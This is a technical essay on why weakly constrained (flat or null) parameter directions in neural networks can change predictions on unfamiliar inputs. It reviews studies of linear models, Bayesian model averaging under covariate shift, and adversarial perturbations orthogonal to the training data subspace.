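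Maddox and colleagues then prove a theorem about linear models with k weights and n data points, where n is smaller than k. The predictions on the training set are Φβ, where β holds the weights and Φ is a matrix with one row of features per data point. Since Φ has only n rows, at least k − n independent directions u satisfy Φu = 0. A step of any length along one of these directions leaves the training predictions unchanged, because Φ(β + u) = Φβ. These directions are also the flattest eigenvectors of the Hessian. The theorem extends to models that pass a linear output through a fixed function, such as logistic regression.

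The theorem covers only the training predictions. As with any null direction, a step can still change the prediction at a new input whose features are not a weighted sum of the rows of Φ. The Bayesian reading also implies this, because the variance along a flat direction is still α², so training does not reduce the uncertainty that the direction adds to any prediction that depends on it.

Maddox and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a plot of a linear model with sinusoidal features. After a step in an undetermined direction, the model's predictions are nearly the same at the training points and over the whole test range. In a neighbouring example, their features are cos(πx), sin(πx), cos(2πx), sin(2πx) and so on. These features are orthogonal over any interval of length 2, and each has a mean square of ½, so a step of length s in *any* direction changes the predictions by s/√2 in root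 mean square over that interval. If the direction is undetermined, the change occurs away from the training points. If the plotted model uses the same features, then either the step was short or the test range leaves out the places where the predictions change.

### Half the weight norm, and no label changed

The theorem doesn't apply to neural networks, so Maddox and colleagues tested one. They trained a fully connected classifier with 2,181 weights on 1,000 points from a two-dimensional Swiss roll, a dataset whose classes form spirals. The network was small enough for them to compute every eigenvector of the Hessian. They then moved the trained weights in random directions within the span of chosen eigenvectors.

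Moving the weights by about 10, half the length of the whole weight vector, within the 500 flattest directions left every label the same. A step of 0.1 within the 3 sharpest directions substantially shifted the boundary between the classes. Within the 2,000 flattest directions, the loss looked constant near the trained weights and rose only after steps considerably longer than the weight vector.

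Differences in the inputs or the measurements may explain why the Swiss-roll results differ from the digit classifier's. Short steps can't explain it. In the digit experiment, a step of length 1 was probably about an eighth of the length of the initial weight vector, so the Swiss-roll steps were longer relative to the initial weights.

The Swiss-roll inputs have only two coordinates, and both vary across the spiral, so the network has no counterpart to the weights on pixels that are black in every digit image. The experiment therefore doesn't test the most likely reason why the bulk affects unfamiliar images.

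The test inputs also seem to have been close to the data. The text does not give the distance the plotted region extends beyond the spiral, but plots of this kind usually show the data with a modest margin. That would include the gaps between the arms and some space around them, but nothing comparable to white noise. An effect that is invisible near the data may grow with distance, as in the example of the line with a single training point.

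Labels are also less sensitive than probabilities. If a two-class network's logit falls from 8 to 1, the label stays the same, but the probability of that class drops from 0.9997 to 0.73. Belrose and Scherlis compared probabilities, so their test could detect changes that a map of labels would not show.

Maddox and colleagues repeated the test on a convolutional network with about 62,000 weights, trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They computed the 200 sharpest directions and moved the weights randomly along the remaining ones. Even as the steps grew larger, the network gave more than 99% of both training and test images the same label as before.

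This is good evidence about in-distribution inputs. The parameter-function Jacobian has far more rows here than the network has weights, so it need not have any null directions, yet nearly all directions were harmless on average. But a random step is a weak test for exceptions. If 1,000 of the roughly 61,800 directions were sensitive, only about 1.6% of the step's squared length would lie in them. The test images are also ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so the result agrees with what Belrose and Scherlis found on held-out digits.

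Effective dimensionality also predicts performance on ordinary test data. Its correlation with test loss was 0.94 among networks of different widths that fitted the CIFAR-100 image dataset well, and 0.93 among networks that varied in both width and depth. We would expect this if the directions it leaves out have little effect on in-distribution predictions. However, the logarithm of a norm of the weights did about equally well, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98.

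These experiments don't contradict the digit result. They support the claim that flat directions add nothing to the function on data like the training data and, in two dimensions, on inputs near it. The wider claim, that these directions change little on any input, could lead to mistakes in practice. Maddox and colleagues suggest that methods that combine several networks could save computation by avoiding flat directions. For the digit classifier, an ensemble built this way would leave out differences that appear on white noise, where one would want its members to disagree.

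### Sloppy models

A more general argument comes from sloppy models, in which the data determine only a few combinations of parameters well. The eigenvalues of a sloppy model's Fisher information matrix fall off geometrically, so the data constrain each successive combination of parameters less than the one before, by a roughly constant factor. For squared error and softmax cross-entropy, the Fisher information matrix is the Gauss-Newton matrix JᵀAJ from earlier.

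The idea of sloppy models began in systems biology, with large sets of differential equations for protein and gene regulation that contained many unknown rate constants. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) recount in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* that these constants could vary by many orders of magnitude with little effect on the fit or on predictions for new data. They add that sloppy models often predict well under conditions unlike those used for fitting, and cite predictions for new drug regimens. If the same were true of neural networks, flat directions might not matter even on out-of-distribution inputs.

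How far this goes depends on how new the conditions are. Suppose an enzyme breaks down a drug at the rate Vs/(K + s), where s is the drug's concentration and V and K are unknown constants. At low concentrations the rate is close to (V/K)s, so measurements there determine the ratio V/K but not V or K separately:

| Concentration s | Rate with V = 10, K = 100 | Rate with V = 100, K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
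| 1, where we fitted the model | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 50 |

At ten times the original concentration, the two settings still agree to within about 9%. At a thousand times, they differ by a factor of more than five, because the enzyme saturates and V now affects the rate separately. The importance of a sloppy direction can therefore depend on which new condition is tested.

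Mao and colleagues also explain why the argument doesn't carry over directly to deep networks. In the older models, the equations limit the range of possible predictions. Their example is a smooth function on the interval from −1 to 1, written as a power series. If the series converges out to a radius R greater than 1, the coefficient of xᵏ is at most a constant times R⁻ᵏ, so the later terms hardly matter, wherever in the interval one measures. This limit comes from the form of the model, so it also holds for new inputs within the interval, but not for inputs arbitrarily far outside it. With R = 2, the bound on the tenth-power term is about 0.001 times the constant at x = 1, but about 58 times the constant at x = 3.

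Deep networks can fit almost any labels, even random ones, so such a limit on their predictions cannot explain why they have so many weakly determined directions. Mao and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to the data. The variances of images, text and sounds along different input directions also span a very large range, with a few large values and a long tail of small ones. For linear models, Mao and colleagues show how this produces low-dimensional training behaviour.

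If these directions have little effect because of the training data, they can have a larger effect on new data. In a linear model whose training inputs have variance e^(−(i−1)/2) along the i-th input direction, changing the weight for the 21st direction by 1 changes the output by only about 0.007 on a typical training input. On white noise with variance 1 in every direction, it changes the output by about 1, roughly 150 times as much. This agrees with the digit experiment, where replacing the training images with white noise nearly eliminated the bulk.

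*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) compared 151,407 networks saved during training from 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10. The networks differed in architecture, size, optimiser, regularisation and initial weights. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in the distances between their predictions, and 50 dimensions captured 98%, out of a possible 450,000. This shows how little networks with very different weights differ on familiar images, but the distances were measured only on the training images, so we can't tell from them whether the same networks also agree on white noise.

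### Approximate symmetries

The argument that would imply the most about all inputs is based on symmetry. Moving the parameters along an exact symmetry direction doesn't change the network's output on any input, so if most flat directions were close to symmetries, most of them might have little effect on any input. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, argue that approximate symmetries cause most of the flatness in fully connected networks.

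One analysis starts with a linear network, whose output is W₂W₁x, and gradually adds a nonlinearity. In the linear network, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the output unchanged because W₂M⁻¹MW₁ = W₂W₁. With 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, this gives 400 symmetry directions out of 460. The activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 1 − ε, so ε = 0 gives the linear network and ε = 1 gives ReLU.

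Most of the 400 eigenvalues that are zero at ε = 0 grow in proportion to ε². The 20 that correspond to rescaling a hidden unit stay at zero. At ε = 1, the network has 63 large eigenvalues, and the eigenvectors of the small ones still lie almost entirely in the linear network's symmetry subspace. The training inputs are Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction, so the flatness cannot be explained by directions in which the inputs don't vary.

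"Weakly broken" is a relative term, though. For this network the Hessian is exactly

H = (1 − ε/2)² H_lin + (ε/2)² H_abs

where H_lin belongs to the linear network and H_abs to one that uses absolute values instead. At ε = 1, both terms have a weight of ¼. The curvature along each former symmetry direction is small compared with that along the sharpest directions, but the nonlinearity itself is not a small correction.

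Kühn and Rosenow also trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 units on CIFAR-10, where it reached 53% test accuracy. They rescaled the images so that 100 input directions had equal variance and the others much less. For comparison, they copied the trained weights into a network without ReLUs and counted its directions, treating the low-variance inputs as constant:

| Directions in the linear comparison network | Number | Inputs on which they change the predictions |
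|---|---|---|
| Mixing hidden units and undoing it in the next layer | 32,768 | None |
| First-layer changes that the later layers ignore | 350,336 | None |
| Shifting all class scores together | 128 | None |
| Weights on low-variance input directions | 26,748 | Those that vary along these directions |
| Remaining directions | 900 | Ordinary images |

Apart from nine outliers, the 900 sharpest directions of the real network had almost no overlap with the comparison network's flat subspace. This low overlap is the real evidence, because the flat subspace is so large that a random direction would have an overlap of 0.998 with it. The 5,000 sharpest of the 410,880 directions, the only ones computed, covered 95% of the 900 dimensions outside the flat subspace, so the other 405,880 must lie almost entirely within it.

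The 93% of directions in the table are null on every input only in the linear comparison network. With ReLUs, the architecture guarantees this for 384 directions, of which 256 rescale hidden units and 128 shift the class scores. The others are approximately null on the training images, and their effect on other inputs depends on the ReLUs.

A small network shows how. Let f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), and suppose both coordinates are positive in all the training data. Add t to the first unit's weight on x₂ and subtract t from the second unit's outgoing weight:

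f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + tx₂) + (1 − t)ReLU(x₂)

On the training data, both units are active for any positive t and the output is still x₁ + x₂. In a linear network, this change would be a symmetry, leaving the output the same on every input. Here, at t = 0.5, the output on (3, −2) falls from 3 to 2, because the second unit is off and doesn't cancel the change in the first. So a direction can come from a symmetry of the linear network and be exactly null on the training data, but still affect the output on inputs that activate a different set of units.

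Even in the linear comparison, many parameter directions are null only on the data. The 26,748 tied to low-variance input directions are under 7% of the total, but they outnumber the remaining 900 by almost thirty to one. They would change the output for an image that varies strongly along those input directions, such as one with fine-grained noise.

Kühn and Rosenow compare eigenvectors of the training loss and do not measure predictions on unfamiliar inputs, but the digit classifier provides a partial check. By the same counting, if the classifier were linear, 4,225 of its 4,810 parameter directions would have no effect on its output for any input. On white noise, steps along the bulk had about the same effect as other steps. They should have had much less effect if the nonlinearity broke these symmetries only slightly there. Approximate symmetry may still explain much of the flatness on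 training data.

### Predictions that drift towards a constant

The remaining argument is that if a network gives nearly the same output for all sufficiently unfamiliar inputs, a null direction might change little on them. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often do move towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best prediction the network could make without using the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes.

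They tested this on eight datasets, including corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, sketches and artistic renderings of ImageNet classes, household objects in different visual styles, skin images from different countries, blurred faces, and Amazon reviews by new users. They used convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text, with three different loss functions. To measure how unfamiliar a dataset was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The classifier's average confidence gave a score from 0.5, when it could not tell the two apart, to 1. As the score rose, the network's predictions generally moved closer to the constant.

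In the Amazon reviews comparison, Kang and colleagues kept only reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident on their mistakes, so this selection alone probably brought the predictions closer to the constant. The image results do not have this problem.

Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. Adversarial digits, altered deliberately to mislead the network, moved its predictions away from the constant. So did random speckled noise on faces, in a network trained to estimate age. That network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, and the researchers suggest that it may have treated uneven texture as wrinkles. Its predictions did move towards the constant on blurred faces, so distance from the training data alone doesn't determine what a network predicts.

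Their explanation is that a layer's weights respond most strongly to the few directions that its inputs occupy during training. Unfamiliar inputs produce internal signals that lie partly outside those directions, so the signals shrink from layer to layer. The biases, which do not depend on the input, therefore largely determine the output. In their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the output from the biases alone was close to the best constant prediction.

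This mechanism also shows how null directions could affect OOD predictions. Suppose a layer has weights (1, 0) and receives the signal (1, 0) during training, so it outputs 1. An unfamiliar input produces the signal (0.3, 0.9), which is almost as long, but the layer outputs only 0.3 because its second weight is zero. Changing that weight to 0.5 raises this output to 0.75 but leaves the training output at 1, so the second weight is a null direction on the training data.

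So the drift towards a constant depends on where training leaves the network along its null directions. Kang and colleagues did not move the weights after training, so they did not test whether the drift survives such a move. Their theoretical analysis concerns deep networks in which gradient descent favours solutions with small weights. Weight decay also favours small weights, and they used it on five of the eight datasets. It can't fully explain the drift, because the other three datasets showed the same trend without it.

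Moving a network's parameters along null directions can still change its predictions even when they have drifted most of the way to the constant, because its probabilities are no longer saturated. The digit classifier also has only one hidden layer in which signals could shrink, and nothing in training pushed its weights along the bulk to be small.

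## Training data confined to a subspace: corrupted images and adversarial inputs

In the digit classifier, bulk steps probably change predictions on inverted digits in large part because they change the weights on pixels that are always black in training. One can prove that this kind of effect occurs when all training inputs lie exactly in a subspace of the input space. The components of the first-layer weights orthogonal to the subspace then receive no gradient, but if a test input leaves the subspace, the network multiplies the part outside by whatever values those components hold. Those values, and therefore the harm to predictions, depend on how the network is trained.

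### Why the orthogonal weights receive no gradient

A neuron in the first hidden layer computes a = w·x + b and applies its activation function to a. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on one example with respect to w is

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) x

This is a number times the input, so every step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of training inputs to w. If those inputs all lie in a subspace P, the part of w orthogonal to P keeps its initial value for the whole run. The later layers affect only the number ∂L/∂a, so the argument holds at any depth. (Momentum doesn't change it either. Adam rescales each coordinate separately, so its steps can leave P, unless P is simply the set of images in which certain pixels are black.)

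If we split both w and a new input x into a part in P and a part orthogonal to it, then

w·x = w_P·x_P + w_⊥·x_⊥

The last term is zero on every training input, so changing w_⊥ by any amount leaves the network's predictions on the training data unchanged. With m neurons in the first layer and ℓ input dimensions missing from the data, there are mℓ of these null directions.

Training can change every individual weight and still leave the parameters unchanged along some direction. Suppose a linear neuron without a bias starts at w = (0.7, −0.1) and learns from the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2), with targets 2 and 4. Each step adds the same amount to both weights, so training ends at (1.4, 0.6), and the difference between the weights is still 0.8. The neuron fits both examples perfectly, but it outputs 2.8 on (2, 0) and 1.2 on (0, 2). If it had started at (0, 0), it would have ended at (1, 1) and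 output 2 on both.

### Random weights in a Bayesian average

Bayesian methods put different values in these directions. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data, which is usually an independent Gaussian for each weight with mean 0 and variance α². Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior,

p(W | D) ∝ p(D | W) p(W)

where the likelihood p(D | W) measures how well the weights W fit the data D. Bayesian model averaging draws many networks from the posterior and averages their predictions. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution is the single network with the highest posterior density. For a Gaussian prior, −log p(W) is ‖W‖²/(2α²) plus a constant, so finding the MAP solution amounts to ordinary training with weight decay.

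Averaging the predictions of many plausible networks can be less accurate on unfamiliar inputs than using a single network. A study led by Pavel Izmailov compared this Bayesian average with the MAP solution for ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The average was over 5 percentage points more accurate on ordinary test images, but on the most heavily pixelated versions of those images it reached 44%, against 69% for MAP. A later paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), traces this kind of failure to parameter directions that the training data leave undetermined.

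Their simplest case is a dead pixel, one that is zero in every training image. Let w be a weight attached to it and W₋ all the other weights. The likelihood doesn't depend on w, and the prior is a product, so

p(W | D) ∝ [p(D | W₋) p(W₋)] p(w)

The posterior of w is therefore the same as its prior. Each sampled network has a new random value of w, while in the MAP solution w is 0, where the prior density peaks. When Izmailov and colleagues plotted first-layer weights for MNIST, the MAP weights near the image border were almost blank and the sampled ones looked like noise.

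The dead-pixel result generalizes to any linear relation Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ = 0 that all training inputs satisfy, where c has length 1. For each first-layer neuron, the combination Σⱼ cⱼwⱼ of its incoming weights has the posterior N(0, α²), and its MAP estimate is zero. The proof is to rotate the input space so that c becomes the first coordinate axis. Rotation does not change an independent Gaussian prior with equal variances, and the new first coordinate is zero for every training input, so the dead-pixel argument applies.

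Izmailov and colleagues also state the result for relations of the form Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ = c₀, but their claim that departures from the relation never affect MAP predictions seems too strong. It holds fully only when c₀ is zero. Suppose a pixel is always 1 in the training data. Its weight w and the neuron's bias b then affect training predictions only through their sum. If that sum has to be 1, weight decay makes each of them ½, and in a test image where the pixel is 0, their contribution to the neuron's input falls from 1 to ½. The proof treats the bias as a weight on an extra input, and the perturbation that leaves MAP predictions unchanged requires changing that input, which is fixed at 1 for test images too.

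In Bayesian linear regression, random weights with mean zero cancel out in the average, so the average prediction equals the MAP prediction and leaving the subspace only adds uncertainty. ReLU neurons prevent this cancellation. Suppose 100 dead pixels take the value 1 at test time and their weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, as under the Gaussian prior used in the MNIST experiments. Each neuron's input then gains a random term with a standard deviation of 1. A neuron whose input would otherwise be 0 outputs about 0.4 on average instead of 0, whatever digit the image shows.

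### Noise along chosen directions

In the most direct test, Izmailov and colleagues added Gaussian noise to MNIST test images along principal components of the training images, which are orthogonal input directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They used either the 50 components with the highest variance or the 50 with the lowest. The MAP network and the Bayesian average were about equally robust to noise along the high-variance components, but only the MAP network was very robust to noise along the low-variance ones. Because the noise differed only in direction, this is much better evidence for the mechanism than a drop in accuracy on corrupted photographs, which may have many causes.

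Sampled weights along the low-variance components also followed the prior almost exactly. By itself, this match would be weak evidence that those weights don't affect predictions on the training data. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using the function x·Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ with M hidden units, where the data fix the sum Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ at some value β. As M grows, the variance of each weight approaches its prior variance, and the covariance between uᵢ and vᵢ, which is β/M, goes to zero. Each weight then appears unaffected by the data, yet changing it while holding the others fixed still changes the output on the training data. The noise test rules out this possibility for MNIST.

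For a fully connected network on MNIST, the paper gives these accuracies:

| Test images | MAP | Sampled posterior | Mean-field approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| Rescaled | 77.6% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |
| Edges only | 68% | 63.3% | 70% |

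The sampled posterior comes from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which approximates the true posterior closely but takes hours on several accelerators even for small networks. The mean-field approximation uses a separate Gaussian for each weight, so a weight that belongs to both a constrained and an unconstrained combination has only one variance. If the data make that variance small, the unconstrained combination gets a small variance too, so the approximation should harm out-of-distribution predictions less than the sampled posterior does.

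The brightness row doesn't fit the dead-pixel account well. If a pixel is always zero in training, the mean-field approximation also leaves that pixel's weights at their prior, and brightening the image makes those pixels nonzero. The approximation should therefore have failed on brightened images, but it beat even the MAP network. Dead pixels may be only a small part of the problem on these images. Another possibility is that normalising the images moved black pixels from zero to some other constant. The untrained directions would then mix several weights, and the mean-field approximation would keep the weights small along those directions.

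A deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of independently trained MAP networks, did better than the Bayesian average on most of the corruptions, so averaging itself is not the cause.

The same mechanism can reduce accuracy on in-distribution inputs. With very few training images, some input directions are constant across the training set but vary in the test set. With 50 MNIST training images, the MAP network reached 66.4% accuracy on ordinary test digits and the Bayesian average reached 53.4%. With 100 images, they reached 74.3% and 65.4%, and with 1,000 they were nearly equal, at 90.2% and 90.3%.

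### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies one small filter at every position in the image, so each weight is used on many pixels, and a dead pixel doesn't necessarily leave any weight untrained. Izmailov and colleagues show that the same result holds for the patches the filter is applied to. If every K × K patch in the training images satisfies the same linear relation, the corresponding combination of filter weights follows the prior in a sampled network and is zero in the MAP network.

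Convolutional networks should therefore respond to corruptions differently from fully connected ones. Moving a digit sideways puts ink on pixels that used to be black but hardly alters the set of 5 × 5 patches, and a convolutional Bayesian network was very robust to this shift. Gaussian noise adds variance along every patch direction, including those in which ordinary patches don't vary, and it badly degraded the network's performance.

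Brightness and fog can also stop a filter from passing any information to later layers. Adding a constant s to every pixel shifts the filter's output by s times the sum of its weights. If the shift is large and negative, the ReLU after the filter outputs zero everywhere. On these two corruptions, one convolutional Bayesian network with a Laplace prior did no better than guessing, while the deep ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90%.

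Izmailov and colleagues expect their analysis to apply to deeper networks because ResNet-20 and their small convolutional network are vulnerable to similar corruptions. But they ran the test with directional noise only on MNIST, so it is unknown how much of ResNet-20's 25-point gap on pixelated images comes from untrained filter directions.

### A prior that follows the images

If the trouble comes from the prior's variance in directions the data don't cover, one remedy is to make that variance small. The EmpCov prior does this for the first layer. It replaces the variance α² in every direction with the covariance matrix

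αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α now sets the overall scale, and ε is a small positive constant. Along a principal component with variance σ², the prior variance is ασ² + ε, so in a direction where the inputs are constant it is only ε. The prior needs the training images but not their labels. For convolutional layers, Σ is the covariance of the patches.

EmpCov improved the Bayesian average on most corruptions for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and brought its performance close to that of deep ensembles. For a convolutional network on MNIST, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. The same network improved little on brightness and fog and did slightly worse on images with a stripe. Penalising the sum of each filter's weights helped greatly with brightness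 and fog but not with Gaussian noise. On low-contrast CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average with EmpCov still did worse than the MAP network.

EmpCov also fails when the misleading feature varies a lot in training. Izmailov and colleagues tested this with a version of MNIST in which ten added pixels reveal the label during training but not at test time. With the fully connected network, the Gaussian prior gave 90.8% accuracy and EmpCov 87.0%. The ten pixels dominate the leading principal components, so EmpCov allows them large weights. The network has learned to use these pixels, so the directions responsible are not null on the training data, and no treatment of null directions would fix the problem.

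### Ordinary training without weight decay

Izmailov and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with four strengths of weight decay, including none. Weight decay helped with some corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, but SGD without it remained competitive, even though the untrained directions then keep their initial values and one would expect SGD to suffer in the same way as the Bayesian average.

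They attribute this to small initial weights, and a comparison of weight sizes roughly supports the explanation. With 784 inputs, the common initialisation assumed earlier for the digit classifier gives each first-layer weight a standard deviation of 0.036. The prior's standard deviation was 0.1, almost three times as large. They also trained networks without weight decay, drawing the initial weights uniformly between −b and b, with b ranging from 0.001 to 1. Smaller values of b gave better accuracy on most corruptions.

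This last experiment doesn't isolate the untrained directions, because b changes the starting point of every weight and may also change what the network learns from the data. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), separates the two effects and considers adversarial perturbations, which are a harder test than random noise.

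### Small perturbations orthogonal to the data

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network give a different answer. Melamed and colleagues study the network

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x)

with m hidden neurons, d inputs and no biases. The sign of N(x) is the predicted class. Each wᵢ starts from a Gaussian with variance 1/d per weight. Each uᵢ is 1/√m or −1/√m at random and stays fixed, so gradient descent trains only the first layer, using the logistic loss and no weight decay. All training inputs lie in a linear subspace P of dimension d − ℓ. Apart from that, the theorems assume nothing about the number of examples or how the labels depend on the inputs.

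The first theorem gives the network's sensitivity at a point x₀ in P. The gradient of N with respect to the input, restricted to the directions orthogonal to P, is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the active neurons, where ŵᵢ is the untrained part of wᵢ. The untrained parts are still independent Gaussian vectors, and they have no influence on which neurons are active at x₀. If k of the m neurons are active, the squared length of the sum is about kℓ/(md), and the theorem guarantees a length of at least

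√(kℓ/(2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16).

For example, with 784 input coordinates, data in a 32-dimensional subspace and half the neurons active, the gradient orthogonal to the data has a length of about 0.69. If N(x₀) = 3 and the gradient stays roughly constant, a perturbation of length 4.3 brings the output to zero. An input whose coordinates have a typical size of 1 has length 28, so the perturbation is about 15% as long as the input.

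A random perturbation orthogonal to the data is much weaker because it is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. With 752 orthogonal dimensions, its typical effect is smaller by a factor of √752, or about 27, so a random step of length 4.3 would change the output by only about 0.1. This helps to reconcile the two papers, because the initial values that plain SGD leaves unchanged can be small enough for random corruptions to do little harm but large enough for an adversary to exploit.

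A large gradient does not guarantee that the class changes, since neurons can switch on or off along the way. The second theorem deals with this, at the price of a strong assumption:

ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d)

Let k′ be the number of neurons that are active at x₀ and have an output weight opposite in sign to N(x₀). Then with probability at least 1 − 5(me^(−ℓ/16) + d^(−1/2)), there is a perturbation z orthogonal to P that changes the predicted class and satisfies

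‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 |N(x₀)| (m/k′) √(d/ℓ)

When N(x₀) is positive, the proof constructs the perturbation z by adding the untrained parts ŵᵢ of all neurons with negative output weights, subtracting those of all neurons with positive output weights, and multiplying the result by a number α. For each neuron, the product wᵢ·z contains the neuron's own term, ±α‖ŵᵢ‖², which is about αℓ/d in size, and a sum of cross terms with the other neurons, which is about α√(ℓm)/d. If ℓ is large enough compared with m, the neuron's own term dominates, so z raises the input of every neuron with a negative output weight and does not raise the input of any neuron with a positive one.

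The k′ neurons that were already active and have negative output weights always lower the output. Each one's input rises by at least αℓ/(4d), and its output weight is −1/√m. With α = 8√m·d·N(x₀)/(ℓk′), the output falls by at least 2N(x₀), so it ends at −N(x₀) or below. The direction of z depends only on the weights, so if the length is adjusted for each input, the same direction works for every positively classified input in P and the reverse direction works for every negatively classified one.

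The bound on the perturbation's length scales as √(d/ℓ), so it is about ten times as large when only 1% of the dimensions are empty as when nearly all are. If the fraction of empty dimensions is fixed, this factor stays constant as d grows, while the length of a typical input grows as √d. Melamed and colleagues also argue that training effectively stops once the output on the hardest examples reaches a power of log d, because the loss gradient is then tiny. For those examples, the perturbation therefore shrinks relative to the input as d grows.

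The theorem is of little use for networks of ordinary size. With 784 inputs, the assumption on ℓ allows at most three hidden neurons, and a network with 100 hidden neurons would need roughly 64,000 empty dimensions. The constants are also loose. With N(x₀) = 3 and a quarter of the neurons counted in k′, the bound for the 784-input example is about 140, five times the length of the input. Melamed and colleagues describe the assumption on ℓ as a limitation of their proof technique. The evidence for networks of realistic width comes from the gradient theorem and experiments.

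### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

The gradient orthogonal to P is proportional to the untrained weights, so shrinking them reduces it. If the initial weights have standard deviation β, the gradient is at most

β√(2kℓ/m)

with high probability. The usual choice is β = 1/√d. Melamed and colleagues consider β = 1/(d√2), which brings the gradient down to at most 1/√d. By the same rough estimate as before, changing the class then takes a perturbation about as long as the input itself.

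Weight decay, which they call L2 regularisation, shrinks the untrained weights during training, as it does along any flat direction. With step size η and penalty strength λ, T steps give

ŵᵢ(T) = (1 − ηλ)^T ŵᵢ(0)

How much this helps depends on how long training runs. One of their small experiments used η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, so each step removes a ten-thousandth of the weight, and a tenfold reduction takes about 23,000 steps. A short run with a small penalty may leave most of the initial values in place.

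In that experiment, seven points lay on the line y = x in the plane, and a network with 100 hidden neurons learned to classify them. Under standard training, the boundary between the classes passed close to the points on either side of the line. Dividing the initial weights by 3 or adding weight decay moved the boundary much further away. The same happened with a five-layer network in which all layers were trained, a case the theorems don't cover.

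Melamed and colleagues ran a larger experiment with a three-layer network and two datasets of 784-dimensional inputs: points from a sphere in a 28-dimensional subspace, and MNIST images projected onto their first 32 principal components. They divided the initial first-layer weights by increasing factors and measured how far an attack had to move each of 200 points to change its class. Smaller initial weights made the network more robust to unrestricted attacks and attacks orthogonal to the data, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace. These last attacks serve as a control, which the comparison of different values of b lacked. The difference suggests that the gain comes from the untrained directions rather than from a generally better classifier.

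The training methods therefore differ in what they leave in an untrained first-layer direction:

| Method | Value left in the direction | Typical size per weight with 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent without weight decay | The initial value | 0.036 |
| Gradient descent with weight decay | The initial value times (1 − ηλ)^T | Between 0.036 and 0 |
| MAP solution | Zero | 0 |
| Posterior sample, Gaussian prior with variance 1/100 | A new random draw | 0.1 |
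| Posterior sample, EmpCov prior | A new random draw | √ε |

Fitting the data well doesn't favour any of these rows. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every pair of weight matrices that minimises the training error of a two-layer linear network. In the general solution, the first-layer weights on unobserved input directions are arbitrary. They remain arbitrary even among the solutions with the smallest hidden activations and second-layer weights, because an unobserved direction never contributes to an activation during training. Requiring the smallest possible weights in both layers sets these weights to zero. The network can also ignore an unobserved direction when its first-layer weights are not zero, if the second layer cancels their contribution.

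As in the two-weight example, zero is the right weight for a new feature only if the feature is irrelevant. The corruption tests favour MAP by design, since the noise they add is irrelevant to the label (a noisy 7 is still a 7). If the feature does matter, a network that ignores it becomes no less certain when the feature changes. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, try to fix this by letting the prior depend on the test inputs as well as the training inputs. They consider a feature that hardly varies in training, so that its coefficient is nearly indistinguishable from the intercept. When this feature takes a new value at test time, their model becomes less certain of its prediction. They report better accuracy and calibration than existing methods under several shifts. However, they apply the method only to the prediction layer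 on top of a pre-trained network, so it does not change the untrained directions in the earlier layers.

### Data that only nearly lie in a subspace

Real images rarely satisfy a linear relation exactly, except in cases such as dead pixels. To see the effect of a small but nonzero variance, consider a single weight w on an input with variance σ², fitted by squared error to targets with noise variance 1. Under gradient flow on the average loss, the influence of the initial value decays as e^(−σ²t). With n examples and prior variance α², the posterior variance is α²/(1 + nα²σ²). With weight decay of strength β, the weight converges to σ²/(σ² + β) times the value that best fits the data.

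| Input variance σ² | Influence of the initial value at t = 100 | Posterior variance relative to the prior, n = 60,000 and α² = 0.01 | Weight relative to the best fit, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | Weight is 0 |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 94% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 14% | 91% |
| 1 | Almost 0% | 0.2% | 99.9% |

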